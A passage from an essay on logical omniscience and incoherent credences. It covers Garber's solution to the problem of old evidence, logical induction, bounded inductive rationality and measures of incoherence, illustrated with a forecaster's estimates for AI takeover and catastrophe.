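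The philosophers Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what a person can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring accept that description of the model but doubt that a formal theory should tell people which inferences to make, since anyone who made every inference within reach would fill their head with trivialities. Considering the effort that thinking takes supplies part of what is missing. If a conclusion was within the forecaster's reach and worth the effort, she can reasonably expect criticism for not reaching it. The step from T to C easily meets both conditions.

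### Not knowing and not putting together

These proposals all start from the observation that people aren't certain of everything that logic or mathematics settles. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, denies that this is an observation. He argues that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people saying things like "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", complaining about correct change and blundering at chess, and he thinks we need a theory to infer their credences from this behaviour.

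Sometimes a person is uncertain only about what words mean. Someone walking around in a T-shirt may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. She doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. A forecaster who isn't sure whether "loss of control" covers a benign takeover is in the same position.

Schwarz gives a harder case from chess. He makes a move that lets his opponent force checkmate two moves later. If someone then explained the sequence to him, he would already know every part of it, including where the bishop could move. He had just failed to put the parts together. It seems wrong to Schwarz to say that he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which his move was safe, because it is hard to say what that situation would be, such as whether the bishop couldn't move or its move was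 no threat.

The same goes for the 2% that the forecaster might have placed on T without C. If asked to describe a future in which AI systems have permanently taken control from humans and humans have not permanently lost it, she would probably say that there isn't one. The 2% makes her estimates add up, but it needn't correspond to anything she had in mind. More likely, she thought of one set of considerations when asked about takeover and another when asked about catastrophe, and never compared her answers. If so, either estimate may leave out something she knows. An interviewer who wants her best estimate of both could ask the two questions together and give her time to explain why the numbers differ.

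Schwarz has more sympathy for theories that divide a mind into fragments, each holding part of what the person knows. But he finds them too crude as well, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He isn't sure any simple general theory can predict when someone will succeed in combining what they know.

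## Allowing for implications not yet seen: Garber's weaker standard

Scientists also take time to connect things they already know, and doing so can change their minds as much as a new observation would. In 1915 Einstein worked out what general relativity, his new theory of gravity, implied for Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets explains only part of the shift. Astronomers put the unexplained part at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. Einstein's theory gave 43, and the match made him more confident in it.

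But astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the usual account of learning can't explain why the shift should have affected Einstein's confidence. On this account, people learn by conditioning, so someone who learns E changes her credence in a theory H to her credence in "H and E" divided by her credence in E. Suppose Einstein's credence in his theory was 30%. He was already certain of the shift, so his credence in the theory and the shift together was also 30%, and dividing by 100% leaves it at 30%. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

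Garber developed his standard of coherence in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) as an answer to Glymour. He thinks that asking how Einstein would have reacted if he hadn't known about Mercury's orbit might explain why we still call the orbit good evidence, but not why Einstein's confidence went up in 1915. That year, Einstein learned that his theory entails the orbit. A logically omniscient scientist could never learn this, because her first credence in the theory would already take all its consequences into account.

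Garber therefore blames the problem on the requirement of logical omniscience, which he finds absurd in any case. He says that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds, yet under that requirement only the first makes a person incoherent.

### Why "become more coherent" is not enough

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a simpler way to allow for logical discoveries. Under his rule, someone who learns that H entails E should set her credence in E, given H, to 100%, and then adjust her other credences until they are as coherent as she can make them. Garber rejects this rule for four reasons.

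1. Coherence becomes a goal instead of a requirement, so probability theory says little about what anyone's credences should be today. Garber thinks he could live with this, and later work on logical induction makes a precise theory out of a similar idea.
2. The rule doesn't determine which credences should change. The forecaster with 12% for T (a permanent AI takeover) and 10% for C (catastrophe) could cut the 12%, raise the 10%, or move both. Dogramaci's rule leaves her the same freedom.
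3. People would learn facts about the world by conditioning and facts about logic in some other way, with no good reason for the difference.
4. The rule doesn't solve the problem of old evidence. Einstein was already certain of the orbit, so his credence in it, given his theory, was 100% before he did the calculation. The rule would have had him change nothing.

### A calculator for one problem

Garber wanted people to learn logical facts by conditioning too. Einstein would then need a credence between 0 and 1 in "my theory entails the orbit" before he did the calculation. Coherence seems to rule this out, because an entailment holds either in every possible state of the world or in none. Garber responded by reconsidering what counts as a possible state.

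Garber distinguishes global from local Bayesianism. Global Bayesianism aims to build a scientific robot whose single language can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. A possible state is then a complete and logically consistent description of the world in that language, and the robot has to be logically omniscient. Garber doubts that such a language exists, and statisticians don't work this way. They practice local Bayesianism, which he compares to using a hand-held calculator. They enter only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand and treat each one as a single letter. The meaning of a sentence helps a person decide how confident to be in it, but that meaning isn't entered into the calculator. The possible states are all the ways of marking the letters true or false.

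For any two sentences A and B in the calculator's language, Garber then adds a letter that we read as "A entails B". Because it is a letter, it is true in some states and false in others, so a person can have any credence in it. Unlike Hacking, who made coherence depend on what a person knows, Garber leaves the definition of coherence unchanged and changes only the list of states. A coherent person must still be certain of every tautology that the letters form with "and", "or" and "not".

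So far, nothing links the new letter to entailment except the way we read it. Garber links them with a condition he calls K*:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

Nobody should give any credence to the case where A is true, A entails B, and B is false. So someone who is certain that A entails B must have at least as much credence in B as in A, and someone who is certain that A entails two contradictory claims must give A a credence of 0.

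Garber proved that K* does not bring back logical omniscience. Credences can obey the probability axioms and K* while every sentence of the form "A entails B" has a value strictly between 0 and 1. The only exception is when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, in which case "A entails B" must get 0. In the main step of the proof, Garber lets "A entails B" behave exactly like "not A". A and "A entails B" can then never both be true, so both sides of K* are 0. Nobody would really hold such credences, but they show that the rules don't force anyone to be certain.

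He also gives a numerical example of how old evidence can support a new theory. A scientist is certain of the evidence and has a credence of 0.4 in the theory, 0.4 in "the theory entails the evidence", and 0.3 in both together. When she learns of the entailment, her credence in the theory rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. It rises because she thought the theory much more likely to entail the evidence if it was true (three chances in four) than if it was false (one in six). If she had thought the theory's truth and the entailment were unrelated, her credence in both together would have been 0.16, and learning of the entailment would have left her credence in the theory at 0.4.

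Discovering an entailment can also count against a theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that implied the correct value for gravity's effect on the colour of light. Such a theory would probably be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory implies everything. Jeffrey tried to state general conditions under which discovering an entailment should raise a person's confidence in a theory. One is that learning only that the theory implies something about the subject, true or false, shouldn't lower that confidence.

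Eells shows in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that this fails in ordinary cases. Suppose someone gives a theory a 60% probability and thinks it as likely to entail a known fact as its opposite. If it entails the opposite, it is false. So if she learns that it entails one or the other, without learning which, she can give it a probability of at most 50%. Eells doubts that any general rule exists, because the effect of such a discovery depends on the theory, the evidence and everything else the person believes.

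### A forecaster who hasn't done the sum

Suppose a second forecaster is considering a set of assumptions, A: AI systems run 1% of the world's critical infrastructure in 2030, their share grows by 6% a year until 2100, and humans permanently lose control to them once it passes half. She gives A 15% and C 10%. She hasn't worked out whether A leads to C by 2100, so she gives "A entails C" 50%. Whether A entails C has no bearing on whether A is true, so she treats the two as independent.

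The share would pass half in 2098 and reach 59% in 2100, so A does entail C, but showing this takes arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". She is incoherent by the usual standard, because C can't be less likely than something that entails it, but not by Garber's. K* requires all of the 7.5% she gives to A together with "A entails C" to fall within C, and it fits because she gives C 10%. Here is one way she might divide her credence.

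| | "A entails C" is true | "A entails C" is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 7.5% | 1% |
| A without C | 0% | 6.5% |
| C without A | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Neither | 41.75% | 41.75% |

K* accounts for the 0%. The 6.5% is for something that can't happen, although she doesn't know that yet.

When she does the sum, she drops the right-hand column and doubles the left. A stays at 15% and C rises to 16.5%. If she had divided her credence differently, C could have ended up anywhere from 15% to 20%, as long as she treated the truth of A and the entailment as independent. Her earlier numbers were coherent because she was unsure of the sum. If she had been 80% sure that A entails C, K* would have required at least 12% for C, and her 10% would have been too low even by Garber's standard.

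The result also depends on A being independent of the entailment. Suppose she had studied safeguards for years and had good reasons for her 10%. Learning that A leads to C might then make her doubt A. In Garber's model she would have to express this in advance, for example by giving only 3% to A together with "A entails C". After the sum, A would fall to 6%, and C could be as low as that. So Garber's rule gives an exact answer only to someone who formed these credences before doing the sum. Garber lets people add a sentence to the calculator whenever they start to consider it, but someone who learns of the entailment without ever having wondered about it has no such credences. She has to decide which number to move, just as she would under Good's rule.

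### Which sentences to enter

By Garber's standard, whether the forecaster with 10% for C and 12% for T is at fault depends on how we write C, even though her beliefs are the same either way. Catastrophe here means extinction or a permanent loss of control, so we could write C as "T or extinction". T then implies C by the meaning of "or" alone, so she was incoherent even before the interviewer said anything. If we instead give C its own letter, "T without C" becomes a possible state. She can assign it 2%, which makes her numbers coherent.

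Whether this is a flaw depends on how we use the standard. Garber describes two pictures of the Bayesian's role, as thought police who club people into line when they reason badly and as a designer of ideal learning machines. He sees little difference between them but prefers the second. Choosing the letters is harmless for a forecaster working out the consequences of her own views, because she can add more as she needs them, but it is a serious weakness for a critic deciding whether she is at fault. Even the person who gives 30% to rain and 20% to "rain or snow" becomes coherent as soon as a friend enters "rain or snow" as one letter.

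A critic can limit the choice by using the words of the question that the forecaster answered. If a survey asks about "extinction or permanent loss of control" and she gives this 10% but gives extinction alone 12%, she is at fault, because the question contained the "or". This doesn't help with T, because the link between a takeover and a loss of control depends on what the words mean. But the critic can also add the statement "T entails C" and ask how sure she is of it. By K*, she can give at most 10% to T together with "T entails C", so at least 2% must go to the entailment being false. If she is more than 98% sure that a permanent takeover would be a permanent loss of control, she is incoherent by Garber's standard too, even if C is a single letter. Asking may point out the connection to her, as it does with Hacking's standard, but if she replies "obviously", she had probably already seen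 it.

Eells objects to where Garber draws the line between the logical truths a person must be certain of and those they may doubt. Garber requires certainty about every tautology in the calculator's language, including ones too long for anyone to check. Yet he doesn't require certainty that every planet is a planet, because a sentence with "every" goes into the calculator as a single letter. A person must also be certain of a complicated "if A then B", but may doubt that a theory entails the evidence even when that connection has exactly the same form.

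Garber had noticed something close to this. His rules require certainty that "if A then B" is true when it is a tautology, but allow doubt about whether A entails B. He offered an optional extra rule to remove this mismatch, and thought it would do little harm because the entailments that interest scientists are seldom this simple. But the rule doesn't make the long tautologies any easier to recognize. Eells would prefer to draw the line by how complex an inference is, or to treat rationality as a matter of degree, though he doesn't develop a measure. Skipper and Bjerring's count of inference steps could be one.

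### Whether the new sentence means "entails"

Bas van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, argues that K* is too weak to make "A entails B" mean that A entails B. K* guarantees only that we can infer B from A and "A entails B", but we can also infer B from A and "A and B". In Garber's own proof, "A entails B" behaves like "not A". So Garber hasn't shown that what Einstein learned in 1915 was an entailment.

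Van Fraassen then adds another requirement that we expect "entails" to meet. If a person would be certain of B given A, whatever else she might learn, she should be certain that A entails B. Conditioning never raises a credence of 0, so Einstein, who was certain of the orbit, would have remained certain of it whatever he learned. By the new requirement, he should already have been certain that his theory entailed the orbit, so he could not have discovered this later. More generally, van Fraassen proves that under both requirements "A entails B" always has the same credence as "A is false or B is true".

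This would make a large difference to the forecaster who hasn't done the sum. She gives 6.5% to A without C, so her credence in "A entails C" would have to be 93.5%, not 50%. On learning that A entails C, she would remove the 6.5% and scale up the rest, so C would rise only from 10% to 10.7% and A would fall from 15% to 9.1%. With Garber's method, C rises to 16.5% and A stays at 15%.

Garber's answer is more plausible here. Working out 6% growth over 70 years gives the forecaster no evidence about how fast AI's share will grow, so it shouldn't lower her probability for A by six points. Van Fraassen's extra requirement treats being certain of a fact as the same as seeing that something entails it. He accepts that people come to realise that a theory implies something they already believed, but objects that Garber hasn't explained how. K* does contribute very little. It supplies a single zero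 in the forecaster's table, and the other values come from her 50% and the assumption of independence.

### The orbit or the discovery

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, thinks that Garber misidentified the evidence. Einstein and nearly all physicists since have said that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity. Howson agrees that the orbit was the evidence, and says that discovering the entailment caused Einstein's confidence to rise. A drug could also make someone more confident in relativity without being evidence for it. He finds it bizarre that what is ultimately a fact of arithmetic could support a theory of gravity. He also accuses Garber of "selective blindness", because the credences are coherent only if we ignore the structure of the sentences that the letters stand for.

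Howson's alternative treats a probability as a relation between a claim and a stated body of information, not as a record of what someone believes at the time. We can then leave the orbit out of the information and ask how probable each theory makes it. General relativity makes a figure close to 45 practically certain. The older theory makes that figure extremely improbable, because it predicts no unexplained shift and 45 is nine times the margin of error away from zero. Multiplying the starting odds on relativity by the ratio of these two probabilities puts relativity far ahead, unless those odds were minute.

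Howson thinks coherence needn't be weakened for people who miss consequences, since nobody thinks deductive logic should be weakened for them. He ties rationality to the capacity to be convinced by a valid argument. On this view, the 15% and the 10% conflicted before the forecaster did the sum, whatever letters anyone chose, but she would be unreasonable only if she refused to change them once someone showed her the sum. This avoids the trouble over language, though it doesn't tell her whether to change her estimate for A or for C. Howson grants that Garber drew attention to a real gap, since standard probability theory can't yet make sense of how mathematicians talk about the probability of an unproved conjecture.

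### Explanations that fall short of proof

Few assumptions about AI strictly entail a catastrophe, but more of them would make one likely. Hartmann and Fitelson's *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) loosens Garber's approach so that it might cover such cases. It replaces "the theory entails the evidence" with "the theory adequately explains the evidence", and considers whether the best rival theory explains it too.

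They assume, roughly, that a theory is at least as credible if it explains the evidence as if it doesn't, whatever its rival explains. Someone might give the new theory 70% if it alone explains the evidence, 40% if both theories do or neither does, and 10% if only the rival does. If she learns that the new theory explains the evidence, her credence in it is an average of 70% and 40%, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that the rival explains it too. If she learns that it doesn't, her credence is a weighted average of 40% and 10%. So learning that the new theory explains the evidence makes her more confident in it.

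Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but rejects its extension to inductive explanation. Doctors who know that a patient has lung cancer might wonder whether he smokes. If they already know how common lung cancer is among smokers and non-smokers, learning that smoking explains lung cancer gives them no further reason to think he smokes. If they have only just learned the rates, the rates are new evidence, so the problem of old evidence does not arise.

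The remaining cases have no rates at all. Suppose two materials share a warehouse for the first and only time, the warehouse burns down, and a later theory implies that the pair would probably catch fire. Kinney sees no support here for assuming that a true theory is more likely than a false one to explain the fire, because there are no similar events to compare it with. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, acknowledge that none of the many proposed solutions to the problem of old evidence is definitive. They propose that a theory gains support when we become more confident that nothing else can account for what we know.

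An AI catastrophe is more like the warehouse fire than lung cancer, because there is no record of past cases. Suppose the second forecaster's assumptions would make C 80% likely instead of certain. Her 15% for A would then require at least 12% for C, so her 10% is still too low. But the 80% is her own judgment, and if she lowers it to two thirds, all her numbers fit without any change to A or C. If her assumptions made C certain, she would have to change A or C, because C couldn't be less likely than A.

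## Judging coherence over time: logical induction

Garber objected that if coherence is only a goal, probability theory gives little guidance on what anyone's credences should be today. Hacking's standard leaves a similar gap. It lets the forecaster give T (an AI takeover) a higher probability than C (catastrophe) until she learns that T implies C, but it doesn't help her choose her numbers before then. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems by describing a reasoner who starts out incoherent, keeps thinking, and approaches coherence over time.

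"Logical Induction" is about uncertainty that a person could remove by thinking. Suppose a computer is about to print "even" or "odd" and we know what program it runs. We might be unsure of the result because the program's input came from a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might be unsure because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't worked that out. Thinking for longer helps only in the second case. The forecaster has both kinds of uncertainty. She can't work out by thinking alone whether AI systems will take over, but with a little thought she can see that a permanent takeover would be a catastrophe.

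### A market in unproved claims

Imagine a community of mathematicians who keep a public database of proofs. The database grows every day, but slowly, because proofs are hard to find. Our reasoner runs a market alongside it, where every day she posts a price for a ticket on each mathematical claim. A ticket is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is her credence for that day. She has to buy and sell at these prices, and traders look for her mistakes. If she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader can buy one ticket a day. Once the proof is in the database, each ticket is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as the reasoner keeps that price.

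The formal version needs four definitions:

1. A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that lists a finite number of statements each day and never takes one back. On day n, it might list every theorem of basic arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. A *market* is a computable series of price lists, one for each day, that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1.
3. A *trader* is a program that places an order each day after seeing all the prices up to and including that day's. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
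4. To value a trader's holdings on day n, we consider every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the process's list so far. Each marking gives the trader's cash and tickets a value. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all markings, never fall below some fixed loss but rise above any sum we care to name.

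A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and his co-authors call such a market a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion is much easier to satisfy than the ordinary ban on Dutch books, because the bookmaker has limited computing time and can risk only a limited amount. The forecaster fails only if his winnings can grow without limit, so she can lose any finite sum and still pass.

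A trader can profit from how prices relate to each other even if no ticket ever pays out. Suppose it buys ten tickets on one claim at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. The mathematicians then prove that at least one of the claims is true, but not which. Whichever it is, the twenty tickets are now worth at least $10. This is useful for claims like C, which nobody can settle for decades.

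A small change in price must also make only a small change in a trader's order. Suppose traders could instead switch abruptly from buying to selling, and one of the sentences they trade is "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today." At 49 cents the sentence is true, so a trader should buy, and at 50 cents it is false, so a trader should sell. The forecaster could never post a price that left them nothing to gain. A trader whose orders change smoothly must have some price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

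### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process (Theorem 3.6.1), and they construct one. Each day their algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It works through a list that contains every efficient trader, considering the first n traders on day n.
2. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than $b.
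3. It combines all the copies into one big trader. The copy of trader k with loss limit b gets a weight of 1/2 multiplied by itself k + b times, so later traders and riskier copies count for less.
4. It looks for prices at which the big trader's order can't gain more than a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, so the gains never add up to more than $1.

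Suitable prices always exist because orders must be smooth. Suppose we raise the price of any ticket the big trader wants to buy and lower the price of any it wants to sell. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the big trader doesn't trade a ticket, buys it for the full $1, or sells it for nothing, so it can't make money.

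The big trader therefore never exploits the market. If any efficient trader could exploit it, the big trader could too, because it holds a fixed share of that trader's winnings and all the other copies together can cost it at most $2. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

The algorithm takes an enormous amount of computing. It finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and it checks each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences in the big trader's order. The number of combinations doubles with every extra sentence. The total running time also depends on the order in which the traders and fractions come up, which the paper leaves unspecified. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its existence does prove that a reasoner without logical omniscience can meet the criterion.

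### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges to a limit (Theorem 4.1.1). If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability (Theorem 4.1.2). They are $1 for theorems and $0 for contradictions, and if T provably implies C, the limiting price of C is at least as high as that of T.

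Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) called it "too weak" for their purposes in *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group. For example, if a slow program will eventually print either 0 or 1, a reasoner could be 100% sure of both answers until the program finishes and then correct herself. If she always did this, she would be coherent in the limit, but her probabilities would become sensible only when she no longer needed them.

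Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a reasoner to notice patterns before she could check each case, so they added three requirements. Her probability for a contradiction has to shrink to 0. If a program can quickly write out an endless chain of claims in which each provably implies the next, her probability for the nth claim on day n has to converge. Most importantly, in any endless series of triples in which exactly one of the three claims is provably true, the probabilities she gives the nth triple on day n have to add up to 1, with an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows. This applies even if the proofs get longer faster than she can read them. The group built an algorithm that meets these requirements, but admitted that it might not give a probability of 10% to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7.

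The logical induction criterion implies all three requirements and more. By Theorem 4.2.1, if a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in the claims of his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no rigorous proofs. Hardy tried to prove the claims, and once enough had held up, he had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

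Theorem 4.5.1 does the same for groups of claims that exclude each other and cover every case. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2. On day n, the market prices the three possible results of the program's nth run. The sum of these prices approaches $1 as n grows, long before anybody could finish the run, though the prices may give no indication of which result is right. For the forecaster, such a group would be "takeover", "catastrophe without takeover" and "no catastrophe". Theorem 4.5.5 extends the result to other relationships, including implication, as long as a program can write out the cases quickly.

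Logical induction also supports Savage's price of ten cents for a ticket on a remote digit of π. If no efficient method predicts the remote digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits further and further out (Theorem 4.4.2). Hacking's standard allowed ten cents but did not require it. Under logical induction, a market that kept pricing such tickets at 30 cents would lose money to a trader that kept selling them.

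### Two cents a day

Suppose the market lists the forecaster's two claims. A ticket on C costs 10 cents, a ticket on T costs 12 cents, and the prices never change. Every day a trader buys one ticket on C and sells one on T, which leaves it with 2 cents in cash. The table shows what one day's trades are worth in each possible future.

| Future | Value of one day's trades |
|---|---|
| T and C | +$0.02 |
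| C without T | +$1.02 |
| Neither | +$0.02 |
| T without C | −$0.98 |

Until someone proves that T implies C, the last row remains possible, and after 99 days the trader's holdings could be worth anything from −$97.02 to +$100.98. If "T implies C" enters the database on day 100, the last row is ruled out. Even in the worst remaining case, the trader has then made 2 cents a day since it started, which is $2 by day 100 and another $7.30 each year after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeded $97.02, its gains have no limit, and its program is very simple. A market that kept these prices forever would therefore not be a logical inductor.

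If nobody ever proves that T implies C, the possibility that T is true and C is false is never ruled out, and the trader's possible loss grows by 98 cents a day without limit. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, even if its holdings do well.

A slightly cleverer trader shows how quickly the gap has to close. Once the proof has appeared, it sells g tickets on T and buys g tickets on C on any day when T costs g dollars more than C. It does nothing on other days, so it can't lose money if C becomes the more expensive ticket. Each day's trade gains at least g × g dollars, which is a twenty-fifth of a cent when the gap is 2 cents. If the market is a logical inductor, these gains must add up to a finite total, so T can cost at least 2 cents more than C on only a finite number of days. The same is true of any fixed gap, however small.

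The criterion doesn't determine whether C should rise or T should fall, and it barely constrains either final price. If the process never proves or refutes C, the final price of C must be strictly between $0 and $1 (Theorem 4.6.2), which doesn't help decide whether 10% is a sensible estimate.

By Theorem 4.6.1, changing a market's prices on any finite number of days, however large, does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day without changing the market's status. Suppose the market kept C at 10 cents and T at 12 cents for a thousand years after the proof, and then corrected them. The first trader would be guaranteed a gain of about $7,300, and would gain about $372,000 in the future with C but not T. Both sums are finite, so the market could still be a logical inductor.

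### Why there is no deadline

So the criterion sets no limit on how incoherent the prices can be today, and no one can calculate in general when they will become accurate. Suppose a method took any theorem and any margin, such as 1 cent, and gave a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the deadlines for 1 cent, a tenth of a cent, and so on. If the sentence was provable, the search would eventually find the proof. If not, its price would settle below $1, so it would miss one of the deadlines. But no procedure can tell for every sentence whether it is provable, so no such method exists (Proposition 5.5.1).

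For the algorithm described above, we can calculate a deadline counted from when the proof of an implication appears, but it is too distant to be useful in practice. The construction caps the winnings of the kth trader, with a loss limit of $b, at 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader that buys C and sells T every day was 100th in the list, waited for the proof before it started, and had a loss limit of $1. Its cap would be about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. Even if we value its tickets assuming the outcome most favorable to it, the trader would take about 2 × 10^28 years to reach the cap, and until then the cap doesn't rule out prices of 10 and 12 cents.

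The theory of logical induction doesn't provide usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and it puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists this as a gap to fill.

### Learning which bets to take

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that part of this gap can't be filled. They say no theory can tell people what odds to accept when they bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A theory can only require a reasoner to *learn* to handle problems of a given kind well when they keep coming up.

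Their own theory is about choices instead of probabilities. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

1. Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
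2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to try its recommendations again and again. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. If it can't predict the digits, it may choose badly at first, but it will eventually choose the ticket when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent, using an auction in which hypotheses bid for control and lose credit when the reward is lower than they predicted. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges (Theorem 2), much as the logical induction algorithm needs more than its traders.

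If one of the options always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run (Theorem 3). So a forecaster who met this standard and was repeatedly offered the losing pair of bets on C and T would learn to decline them, because she loses nothing by declining. But her two probabilities might never change. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their criterion can be modified to imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They note in an appendix that neither their theory nor its rivals apply directly to humans.

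### What carries over to a person

None of these theorems applies to someone who gives a probability for a single event. Even a prolific forecaster will state only a few hundred probabilities in her life, and any finite record, however bad, is compatible with the logical induction criterion. A critic can therefore use the theory only as an analogy.

The most useful part of the analogy is how traders make money. They need a simple rule that works on the same reasoner again and again, and they can profit from it without waiting until 2100 to find out whether C happens. Suppose our forecaster gave 12% to takeover and 10% to catastrophe in one interview, and nothing else she has published conflicts. A trader could profit from her once. Suppose another forecaster gives the same two estimates, but also gives 6% to an AI-designed virus killing a million people and only 4% to AI-assisted attacks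 of any kind killing a million people. He does the same on a dozen other topics. A trader could profit from him every time by buying the broad claim and selling the narrow one.

His errors count against him more than her one error does against her, because they suggest a habit. If he has it, his next pair of estimates will probably have the same fault, and so may other unchecked pairs. He seems to react to how vividly a question describes an event, which could affect his catastrophe estimate even with no second number to compare it with. Her error could have many causes, most of which would tell us little about her other answers.

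How easy the pattern is to recognise also matters, but we can't take the theory's idea of "easy" literally for people. An efficient trader can be any program whose running time doesn't grow too fast, and it gets more time to run each day. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that most people struggle to divide 1 by 17, which is trivial for a computer. A fair test for a person would only use rules that an attentive reader could apply unaided, such as the rule about broad and narrow claims.

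In the daily trading example, an interviewer who points out that a takeover is a catastrophe plays the same role as the proof entering the database. A forecaster who then corrects her numbers behaves like a market that learns. If she agrees but still says 12% and 10% in three interviews over the following year, that is worse than the original mistake. The theorems rule out repeating the mistake forever but allow any finite number of repetitions, so whether three should worry a reader depends on how people make such errors.

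Critics also need to be careful about what they count as a repetition. The market posts new prices every day and could correct them each time, but a forecaster who quotes the same published pair in twenty interviews may have made one mistake and repeated it from memory. Garrabrant and his co-authors give a similar example about accuracy. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit of π settles all the claims in each group. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each claim 50%. If a billion claims in a row then came true, she would look like a terrible forecaster, although she had been wrong about only one digit. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that "loss of control" doesn't include a peaceful takeover could produce a dozen conflicting pairs, all of which would disappear once someone explained the term to her.

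## Measuring the size of an inconsistency

How much a bookmaker can win from a forecaster depends on the size of her mistakes as well as their number. Someone who gives 12% to T (a permanent AI takeover) and 10% to C (catastrophe, which includes every such takeover) has made a smaller mistake than someone who gives T 60% and C 10%. A degree of incoherence measures how far a set of credences is from being coherent. We can calculate it from how much a bookmaker could be certain of winning from the forecaster, or from how much her credences would have to change to become coherent.

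### What a bookmaker is sure to win

The bookmaker who sells our forecaster a $100 ticket on T and buys one on C from her is sure to make at least $2. With $1 tickets he is sure of only 2 cents, although her credences are the same. So the loss measures her inconsistency only after we divide it by the size of the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) defines a person's rate of incoherence as the largest loss, relative to the size of the bets, that any combination of bets at the person's own prices can guarantee.

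The rate is 0.01 if we count the total face value of the two tickets, $2, and 0.02 if we count only the largest ticket, $1. The bookmaker can't do better by changing the mix. For example, if he sold her two tickets on T for every ticket on C that he bought, he would lose 86 cents if a takeover happened. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain has a rate of 0.1 by the first method and 0.2 by the second, ten times hers in each case.

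We could also measure a bet by the most that someone can lose on it, which is the deposit they would need to show that they can pay. Our forecaster could lose 12 cents on one ticket and 90 cents on the other, so her rate would be 2 cents divided by $1.02, or about 0.0196. Deposits have a clear meaning in betting, but they give odd results for someone with some confidence in a contradiction. If her credence in it is 0.1%, she will pay a tenth of a cent for a ticket that can never pay out, and lose her whole deposit. Her rate is therefore 1, as it would be if her credence were 40%. Dividing by face value gives 0.001 and 0.4, which makes more sense.

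Schervish and colleagues also apply their measure to a common habit in statistics. Researchers often reject a hypothesis if it would produce data as extreme as theirs less than 5% of the time, and they use the same 5% however precise the data are. In one example, one instrument's errors are typically twice as large as another's. Using 5% with both instruments is equivalent to betting on the same hypothesis as if it were 76% likely with the better instrument and 67% likely with the worse one. The rate of incoherence, using the incoherent person's deposits, can reach 0.083. Our forecaster's rate of 0.0196 is less than a quarter of that, so her inconsistency is small by the standards of ordinary scientific practice.

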